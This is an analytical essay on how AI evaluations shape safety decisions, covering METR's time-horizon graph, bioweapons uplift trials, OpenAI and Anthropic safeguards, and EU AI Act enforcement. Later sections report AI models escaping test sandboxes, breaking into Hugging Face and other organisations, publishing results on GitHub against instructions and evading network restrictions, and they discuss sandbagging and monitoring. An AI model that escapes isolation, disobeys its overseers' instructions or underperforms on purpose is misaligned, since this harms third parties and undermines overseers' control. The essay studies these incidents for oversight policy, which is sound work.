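METR prioritizes measuring models when it needs the results to assess risks from autonomous AI. The time horizon is only one part of these assessments. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR also used an AI monitor to check the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose, and asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading. These assessments are the graph's most direct safety use. But METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI no reason to hold the model back, so they don't show what OpenAI would have done after a worse result.

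Governments have seen the graph too. A policy explainer, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* by foxphilip, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks. Nguyen and Fithian write that the graph helped prompt advocacy for slowing AI development, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders, before the idea became front-page news in summer 2026. If so, the graph was not only cited but also affected what people asked governments to do, though that is not itself a new safeguard.

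### Investors and competing companies

The clearest commercial use is *2026: This is AGI*, a January 2026 essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. It calls the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cites METR's seven-month doubling. It extends the curve to predict that agents will be able to do a day's expert work in 2028, a year's in 2034 and a century's in 2037. It tells founders to plan for agents that do whole jobs.

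In the same month, Kwa warned that even horizons of months or years are hard to interpret. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects of that length involve working with other people. Sequoia's essay goes much further than the data, but it also gives reasons for optimism unrelated to METR. Sequoia wrote that Claude Code and other coding agents had crossed a threshold in the preceding weeks, and listed products already working in medicine, law and recruitment. It named no investment that it made because of the graph, and could have been almost as enthusiastic without it.

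Press coverage makes stronger claims. Kevin Roose reports in the New York Times (reprinted in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores. He writes that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping the curve rising, and that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the graph is holding up the world's stock markets. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon made a similar remark in November 2025. But Roose gives no example of a company that trained a model differently or bought more chips because of its position on the graph, and companies had large commercial reasons to build better agents anyway.

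Investors can also ignore METR results that make AI look less useful. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, AI tools made software developers 19% slower, though the developers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Sceptics cited the trial as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. METR later estimated that newer tools gave a speed-up of about 20%. Spending on AI continued throughout, which suggests that a single study or graph has limited influence on it.

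Even a small influence could matter, given the sums involved. If spending on AI doubles every year, a graph that raised it by 1% would make it reach each later level about five days sooner. Five days is an upper estimate of the acceleration, since some of the extra money would only raise the price of scarce chips and electricity. Nobody has measured the real percentage. It is reasonable to regard the graph's effect on investment as minor if one thinks the percentage is well below 1%, but not if one takes Roose's remark about stock markets seriously.

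### The comparison with Moore's law

In June 2026 a contributor to METR's task collection published *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, an essay against this kind of work. The author begins by asking whose decisions the graph informs, and accepts that it helps safety researchers plan their work and write safety cases. But the most widely read pieces about the graph, including Roose's article and Sequoia's essay, do not seem to emphasise safety more than other writing about advanced AI.

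The essay's author sees AI risk as a conflict between the industry, which gains from automating work, and the public, which bears much of the danger. On this view, information that helps the industry more than the public makes matters worse. The author thinks the graph helps the industry more, because ordinary people already learn roughly what AI can do by using AI products. But investors can use the same products and often see companies' revenue too, so they may learn little from the graph that they could not learn elsewhere. The author's best counter-argument is that governments seem to learn from such evidence, and may serve their citizens better than companies do.

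The essay's more original claim is that the time-horizon graph helps to cause the progress it predicts, as Moore's law did. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, and journalists and METR itself have compared the graph to it. Gordon Moore, who co-founded a chip company, called the law "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 2000, because companies invested enough to keep up with the curve for fear of falling behind. Carver Mead, who coined the name, said in 1992 that the law was really about human activity and "what you're allowed to believe". The graph could have a similar effect even if no company trained on METR's tasks, although the author believes that some do try to score higher.

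One reader replied that METR published the graph in March 2025, too late to influence any model up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is correct, so the graph could have affected only progress after the trend it first reported. Horizons did grow faster in 2025 than in 2024, but companies were also expanding reinforcement learning at the time, and Kwa and colleagues had already suspected that the trend sped up in 2024. The timing therefore can't show whether the prophecy is self-fulfilling. If companies had aimed for a seven-month doubling time, progress should have stayed near that rate, but it was much faster. That is still consistent with Moore's remark that companies were investing to move *at least* as fast as the curve.

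The same reader argued that AI progress follows from computing power, data and new techniques, which makes it more like physics than like Moore's law. But people decide how much computing power to buy, and if a graph leads them to buy more, it would speed up progress even if a given amount of computing power always produced the same ability. The reader's other examples were about safety. METR had used an aggressive extrapolation of time horizons to argue that further development over the six months after GPT-5.1 would pose low risk. An assessor who knows the rate of growth can estimate the risk from models that do not exist yet, which a test of one model can't do alone.

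Nguyen and Fithian mention the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's rival comparison with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped make climate change a matter for governments. But evidence of AI progress can attract money, whereas measuring carbon dioxide didn't lead anyone to burn more coal. Which comparison fits better depends on whether governments or investors respond more strongly to the graph.

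The essay still recommends tests that imply how developers should change their systems, such as METR's work on how easily people or other AI systems can monitor an agent. If companies compete on such a test, they make their agents easier to supervise. A time horizon doesn't imply any such change, so companies that compete on it just build more capable agents.

### Barnes's case for outside visibility

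METR says it aims to give the world evidence-based early warnings and ways to check what AI companies are doing about risk. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Barnes argues for this mainly by pointing to models the public can't see. A company could build extremely dangerous systems and use them internally, and outsiders would have no way to know about them or to decide whether the company should build something stronger. Barnes does not want the gap between what companies have and what anyone else has examined to grow without limit. Barnes also expects most people to agree that even a 1% risk of destroying civilisation is too much to accept for getting AI's benefits sooner, but they can say so only if they know about the risk.

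Barnes therefore thinks companies should assess a model's danger before training it, using the best existing model and the known rate of progress. Once training is finished, thieves could steal the model, staff will want to try it, and the company will have spent too much to leave it unused. Barnes even suggests that testing before release could do harm if it delays the release, because outsiders would have less time to examine the model and raise the alarm. A company can usually withdraw a released model, unless it has let people download it.

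The time-horizon graph does only part of what Barnes wants. Its trend helps with planning before training, but it shows public models, which outsiders can already use. Measurements of internal models would do more of what Barnes wants, but they would also give rival companies more information.

### When rivals know each other's progress

Economists and political scientists have modelled races in which developers can move faster by neglecting safety. An influential model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) assumes that the more capable developer always wins, and that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relax both assumptions and compare three cases: nobody knows how capable the developers are, each developer knows only its own capability, or everyone knows every developer's capability.

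Their most important variable is the race's *decisiveness*, or how strongly greater capability improves the chance of winning. If decisiveness is zero, each developer is equally likely to win whatever it does. This is true in a common formula for contests, which gives a developer of strength *x* a chance of *x*^*d*/(*x*^*d* + *y*^*d*) against a rival of strength *y*, where *d* is the decisiveness.

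Suppose two developers are equally strong, and either can become 10% stronger by cutting corners, which brings a 10% chance of disaster if it wins. If *d* = 1, a developer that cuts corners alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%, but its chance of winning safely falls to 47%, so it does better to stay careful. If *d* = 10, cutting corners alone raises its chance of winning to 72% and its chance of winning safely to 65%. Each developer then gains by cutting corners whatever the other does. If both do, they are equally strong again, and each has only a 45% chance of winning safely.

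In such a race, publishing capabilities stops developers from taking risks in the false belief that they are behind. But it can also reveal that two developers are almost level, which is when a small advantage is most tempting. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a race with low decisiveness is safe whatever the developers know. As decisiveness rises, private knowledge is the most dangerous case at first, and public knowledge becomes more dangerous only when decisiveness is high.

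The three researchers also model the case where the loser's carelessness adds to the danger. A weaker developer then has more reason to be careful, because its choices matter even if it loses. But each developer also gets less of the benefit of its own caution, and this second effect is stronger, so the overall risk rises. The researchers warn against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

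The model gives little reason to worry about the time-horizon graph, since companies can test each other's public AI models and already know roughly where they stand. Publishing exactly where each company stands on internal AI models would be more dangerous if AI starts to automate AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly and the race could become highly decisive. However, the model leaves out governments. A regulator that learned that two companies were level might restrain both, and an assessor could tell the regulator without telling the rivals.

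METR's recent work at Anthropic came close to such an arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Newsroom America, METR found that the pace of progress had possibly doubled. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Christiano had expected published results to improve outsiders' understanding far more than developers' speed, but Anthropic evidently thought this evidence would speed up other developers considerably. It also had a commercial interest in keeping the evidence secret. The public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, was often open to several interpretations.

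## Biological-weapons tests and the decision to add safeguards

Tests related to biological weapons have had more visible effects on companies' safeguards than METR's time-horizon graph has. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, because its tests had not shown that the model was safe without the added safeguards. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later.

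### Anthropic's threshold and tests

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. It groups the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needs the ASL-3 safeguards once it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reaches the ASL-4 threshold once it can substantially help a state's weapons programme. Such policies were voluntary in the United States when Opus 4 came out, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out, though European law now requires evaluations.

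Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 separates *rule-out* tests from *rule-in* tests. A rule-out test has a low bar, so a model that fails it is very probably below the threshold. A rule-in test has a high bar, so a model that passes it is very probably above the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually require trials with people and are much harder to run. A model that passes a rule-out test isn't necessarily dangerous, but Anthropic can no longer use that test to argue that the model is safe.

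| Test | Anthropic's bar | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with planning, compared with the internet alone | up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant extra risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Specialist knowledge questions | as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
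| Virology questions with images | experts' average of 22.1% | above | above |

These results are mixed. On one long task, Opus 4 passed the threshold that indicates danger. On the knowledge questions, it did slightly worse than two older Claude models, which had each scored 18, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. The image questions no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones, since even the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten the experts. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the models for three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

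### The trial of planning help

In the planning test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. The control group averaged 25%, participants with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Every plan contained critical failures.

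*Uplift* is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

The small groups justify that caution. Anthropic reports a margin of ±13 points for both the control average and the Opus 4 average. If these margins are standard deviations and each average comes from nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from 1.8× to 3.6×. If they are margins of error for the averages, the interval is wider. The uplift would have reached 2.8× if participants with Opus 4 had averaged only seven points more.

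The upper threshold was also set too high. The control group averaged 25%, so even if everyone who used Claude had produced a perfect plan, the uplift would have been 4×, and no model could have reached 5× in this trial. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also unreachable if it means the difference between the two averages, which could be at most 0.75. The trial could therefore help rule out danger but could not have confirmed it.

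A written plan is also not enough to make a weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that real attackers need materials, persistence and practical laboratory skills, and that it doesn't know how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift. The experts it surveyed disagreed about how much of a barrier the need for practical skills is.

### How far the tests changed Anthropic's decision

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the release as precautionary. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and it reserved the right to turn the safeguards off if further work showed that the model was below the threshold. The safeguards included *classifiers*, separate language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report ways around the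 classifiers. To make the model harder to steal, it limited how much data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions.

Sonnet 4 came out at the same time as Opus 4, took the same tests, did worse on most of them and got only the ASL-2 safeguards. This suggests that the results mattered. But after releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need, so Opus 4 would probably have had the safeguards even with somewhat lower scores. The tests had a clearer effect on Anthropic's earlier decision to start building the safeguards ahead of time. Sonnet 3.7's improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, together with the general pace of progress, persuaded the company to do this. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and expected to learn from using them.

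### OpenAI's High classification

OpenAI reached the same position in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model with High capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also reduce the risk during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them.

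OpenAI classifies a model as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* reports no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, but OpenAI treated it as High anyway. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, this was the first time OpenAI had used the classification for biology. On one biology benchmark, ChatGPT agent answered 4 of 10 questions correctly, compared with 1.5 for o3. Such a short test can't establish much by itself, which is consistent with OpenAI having made the decision under uncertainty.

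Along with the classification, OpenAI had the model refuse suspicious requests and added a system that flags some of them for expert review (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without proof of danger. *ChatGPT Agent*, a more critical review of the release, objected that OpenAI had not said whether its High security controls were in place, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to check. The tests may have improved protection against misuse more than protection against theft of the model.

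OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way. By December 2025, the company was planning as though its new models could pose a high risk, according to an announcement mostly about cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). Once a company applies safeguards to every new model by default, tests for the threshold that triggers them have little effect on its decisions, and the tests that matter are for the next threshold up.

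### How an inability argument works

Anthropic relied on tests to conclude that Sonnet 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold and that both models were below ASL-4. These conclusions are *inability arguments*, the simplest kind of safety case. If an attacker would need the model to do *X* to cause harm *Y* with its help, and the model can't do *X*, then releasing it doesn't significantly increase the risk of *Y*. Low test scores support the claim that the model can't do *X* only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it could, the tasks covered the real threat, and the model wasn't underperforming on purpose.

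To get the best results from its models, Anthropic gave them tools and time to reason, studied their failures and rewrote the prompts. It also used versions without safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. Yet on one of the long virology tasks, the finished models did better than the versions without safeguards. The planning trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change its conclusion.

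Coverage is harder to establish, because an attacker may choose a route that the testers never considered. Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons that could cause pandemics and did not run its own tests for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. For chemical risks, it relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. An American nuclear agency tested the models for nuclear and radiological risks and gave Anthropic only general results.

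Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish only a lower limit on a model's abilities. A model that fails a task might still succeed with a better scaffold or more training, and testers have no principled way to tell when they have found its full ability. In one set of cybersecurity tests, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts.

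Barnett and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, are less pessimistic about testing for misuse by people than about testing for AI systems acting on their own. To assess misuse, testers only need to find more of what a model can do than any attacker could, rather than all of it. They can plausibly do this if the attackers are amateurs and the testers have an unrestricted model that they can train further. It is much less plausible against a well-resourced state, and the testers' advantage largely disappears if attackers steal the model or the developer releases it openly.

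The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities depends partly on security. This is a difficulty for policies like Anthropic's, under which a developer gives a model weaker protection against theft if it tests below the threshold. A thief could do more than an ordinary user, by removing the model's safeguards and training it on dangerous material. Testers would have to allow for this when deciding that the model is safe.

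Deliberate underperformance, often called *sandbagging*, is a greater problem for inability arguments about autonomous AI. A model that recognises a test of its hacking ability might fail on purpose. Developers can sometimes prevent this by training the model on examples of success, but not for attacks that no human has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that milder abilities will reliably appear before dangerous ones. Anthropic did get this kind of early warning with Sonnet 3.7, but a larger jump between models could have left no time to prepare.

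They conclude that more thorough testing within current methods can't remove these limits. This is a strong objection to treating a low score as proof of safety. Better methods can still strengthen the evidence, though they can't make it conclusive. For example, a developer that has tried many scaffolds, with smaller gains each time, has better grounds for its estimate than one that tried a single scaffold.

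### When better measurement removes a precaution

Opus 4 got its safeguards partly because the evidence was inconclusive, so a better test could have weakened the case for them. If the planning trial had produced the same averages with about 120 people per group, the upper end of the 95% interval would have been just below 2.8×, which would have removed this particular reason for caution.

The effect of precision depends on what a developer does when it is unsure. Suppose that the uplift measured with nine people per group has a standard error of about 19%, as in the rough calculation for Opus 4, and that quadrupling the group size halves that error. A cautious developer adds safeguards unless the whole 95% interval lies below 2.8×, while a permissive one adds them only if the whole interval lies above 2.8×. The table shows how likely each developer is to add safeguards to hypothetical models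 with true uplifts of 2× and 3.5×.

| Developer's rule | True uplift | Chance of safeguards, 9 per group | Chance of safeguards, 36 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2× | 56% | 5% |
| Cautious | 3.5× | over 99% | over 99% |
| Permissive | 2× | under 1% | under 1% |
| Permissive | 3.5× | 22% | 67% |

The larger trial mainly leads the cautious developer to remove safeguards from the safer model, but it triples the chance that the permissive developer adds them to the dangerous one. A safety funder should therefore expect precise tests to improve safety more where companies or regulators wait for proof of danger before requiring safeguards.

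Removing an unneeded safeguard can be useful. Anthropic's classifiers use extra computing power and block some legitimate requests, and the people who maintain them could work on other risks. But a larger trial reduces only random error. It doesn't make a written plan a better substitute for real laboratory work, and a developer could rely on a precise but misleading estimate to drop a precaution it should have kept.

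Better elicitation raises measured ability, so it tends to lead to more precautions. More realistic tasks could raise or lower the estimated risk. A good plan is less dangerous than it looks if practical skill turns out to be the main obstacle, but a real attacker may also work on the problem for much longer than two days.

Underestimating a model's abilities can lead to harm under a permissive safety rule, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. During a test, an unreleased model got out of its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports, based on the account of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A more accurate estimate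 would have led OpenAI to monitor the model. A rule requiring OpenAI to monitor any model whose abilities it is unsure about would have had the same effect without new research on evaluation.

OpenAI responded by requiring the monitoring during reinforcement learning for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This takes about 20% more computing power. To apply the requirement, somebody still has to measure whether a new model is as capable as Sol.

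### Commercial value and the risk of guiding misuse

Biological-weapons tests probably speed up AI less than most capability tests do. A company can't advertise that its model is good at planning an attack, and it spends money to stop customers from using that ability. This is why Steiner made an exception for such tests, and it is consistent with Uesato's greater confidence in dangerous-capability tests.

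The separation is incomplete because some of the tests measure skills that legitimate biologists want. Anthropic's set included parts of LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of ordinary laboratory research. OpenAI now sells vetted customers a life-sciences model, GPT-6 Rosalind, at three times the price of its predecessor. A developer of such a model could use tests like LAB-Bench to improve it, but this would mostly make AI better at biology, which contributes much less to general progress than better programming does. Elicitation research is more likely to speed up capabilities. The scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% gave its users a better hacking agent, and similar techniques can improve agents for other work.

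Misuse is the more serious danger in publishing this research. A detailed report on where a model helps and where it fails could show an attacker which steps to use it for. Anthropic did not disclose the specific threats it had studied, to avoid encouraging attempts, and it also withheld some thresholds and results. The tests also require a model without safeguards, which the developer must protect from theft.

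Secrecy makes the tests harder to trust, since outsiders can't judge whether hidden tasks cover the threat. Anthropic partly addressed this by sharing its full assessment with its external testers. Much of the research on methods doesn't face this trade-off. Researchers can use harmless tasks to study how many participants a trial needs, or how to detect deliberate underperformance, and publish everything.

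### From inability arguments to safety cases for training

By 2026, OpenAI could no longer argue that its strongest models were safe because they were incapable of serious harm. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it had. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the classification required stronger safeguards.

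A developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards will hold. Anthropic (2025) had already practised this kind of argument in a pilot report on the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4, and had METR review the assessment. Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold for automated AI research, so no decision depended on the report.

OpenAI has also become more explicit about what its tests miss. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff had told the model to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then published the results on GitHub. Other researchers saw the improved training technique it had posted, and several later records on a public benchmark built on that technique. Running this evaluation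 therefore leaked a small advance in capabilities.

None of OpenAI's existing tests had detected this kind of behaviour. OpenAI suspended access to the model and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. Models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use, which is good evidence that more valid tests can improve safety. But OpenAI could write these tests only after the failures, and it concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do.

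In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models could continue. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require a second employee to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. The case also has to cover the training itself. OpenAI uses AI agents to find and repair faulty training environments so that models don't learn to cheat, and tracks whether models recognise that they are being tested. Repairing graders, which makes training more effective, has thus become part of the evidence for safety.

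OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the handling of a model into research, use by staff and public release. Before the model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop the training or withhold the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

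OpenAI has to measure its isolation and monitoring, as well as the model, to show that those safeguards will hold. On 20 September an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

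Measuring how quickly a company can stop a model does not make the next model more capable, but it can affect the pace of development. After the September incident, OpenAI suspended the training of its most capable models for 11 days while it investigated and added new barriers. A company that can quickly show that its safeguards work can resume training sooner.

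## The European Union's rules: when law depends on valid tests

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the thresholds that led them to add safeguards, and each can change its own. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of the most advanced models to test them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce that requirement since 2 August 2026. A company can now break the law by testing badly, so a regulator may have to prove that a test was inadequate.

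### What the Act and the Code require

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, roughly the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

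The Act doesn't explain how to tell a good evaluation from a bad one. The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

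That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commits companies to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They will often have to use "at least the state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code's standards for these evaluations come from ordinary science. *Internal validity* means the result reflects what happened in the test and not a fault in the method, such as CORE-Bench's overly strict grader. *External validity* means the result also holds outside the test. *Reproducibility* means other people who repeat the test get consistent results. Anthropic's trial, which tested help with planning biological weapons, had weak external validity because writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out.

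The field had little settled advice on how to meet these standards. Two months before the Code came out, the research organisation RAND published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which borrowed practices from psychology, economics, biology and other fields. As the title indicates, RAND presented this advice as preliminary.

The Code also requires companies to use elicitation methods that keep them from underestimating a model or being deceived by it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Companies must match the effort that likely attackers could make, for example by giving the model tools, more computing time or further training.

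The Code also requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes this rule. The evaluators should get access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exemptions: a company may go without external evaluators if it can't find any after reasonable efforts, or if somebody has already shown that a comparable model is safe.

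The second exemption also depends on measurement. Companies show that two models are comparable partly by citing similar benchmark results, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. If both models score 95% on an easy biology benchmark, the new one could still be much better at planning an attack. The company could then be exempted from the outside test that would have found the difference, because the benchmark was too easy to reveal it.

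During development, companies may use quicker automated tests that don't have to meet the Code's quality standards. This saves effort, but a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's unreleased model did when it broke into Hugging Face.

### What the Commission can find out for itself

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules and can demand documents and information from a company. If those are insufficient to judge whether the company complies, *Article 92* of the Act lets the office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of 60 independent scientists.

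The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets its testers ask for the same access as the company's employees, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The company must not impose limits that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that it can't see the testers' questions, which would help keep those questions out of the next model's training data.

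The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward, since groups that have worked with those companies hold much of the experience in testing unreleased models. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that the views it sets out may change as the field develops.

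In January 2027 the office will also hold a workshop on evaluators who work inside a company for an extended period. The questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* include when a company may redact a report, and whether the report should state how the redactions affect its conclusions. Redactions removed most of the most informative evidence from METR's October assessment of Anthropic. A regulator with access to the full evidence could check METR's interpretation without revealing the details to rival companies.

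### What the Commission would have to prove about the break-ins

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's new powers began, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in days earlier. Constantin (2026), drawing on Euronews reporting, writes that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

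The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies have admitted the break-ins, and computer logs and the victims' records can fill in the details, so no benchmark is needed to prove that they happened. Documents would also be the main evidence if the Commission accused a company of reporting an incident late or giving incomplete answers.

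Measurement matters if the Commission has to show that a company should have foreseen the danger. OpenAI had underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face. Its risk assessment looks careless if a competent evaluation at the time would have revealed the model's ability, but is easier to defend if no available test would have done so. Internal messages could settle the question more simply, for example by showing that staff had already seen the model try to escape.

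The case may depend on whether the Act covers the companies' internal tests, a legal question that testing can't settle. The Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains, and some lawyers conclude that the internal tests are therefore outside the law. But *Article 55* requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

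### Following the elicitation clause through

Suppose the Commission accused a company of not trying hard enough to bring out a model's abilities when testing whether it could help with cyberattacks. The Commission would have to identify the likely attackers and the elicitation methods that were state of the art at the time. It would also need evidence that the company's weaker methods had made the model look less capable. To justify a large fine, it would probably also have to show that a better test would have changed the company's decision about the risk.

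CORE-Bench would be an easy case of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, than with the benchmark's old scaffold. If a company had used the old scaffold to argue that the model was safe, a regulator could point to a better one that the company already sold. The cybersecurity tests in which GPT-4 Turbo improved greatly with a new scaffold would be a harder case. If researchers invented the better scaffold after the assessment, it would show that the first result was too low but would not prove that the company was careless.

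Evaluators also disagree about how many attempts to allow. Anthropic reported results from five attempts on some of the weapons-of-mass-destruction tests it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model has a 10% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*k*. That comes to 41% for five attempts, 52% for seven and 88% for twenty. If the danger line were 50%, a company could therefore find the model safe using five attempts while the Commission found it dangerous using seven.

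The right number of attempts depends on the threat. An attacker can try a hundred versions of a hacking program and see at once which one works, so it is realistic to allow many attempts. Someone following faulty laboratory instructions may lose weeks before noticing the mistake. Researchers could measure how much attackers gain from repeated attempts in each case, which would give a regulator a reason to choose one number over another.

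Chance can also make two test results differ. If a company reports 40% on 50 tasks and the Commission's experts get 52% on another 50 of the same kind, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the 12-point gap could be luck. With 500 tasks in each set, the standard error would be about 3 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence of a real difference. But a test of dangerous abilities with hundreds of realistic tasks may be too expensive to build.

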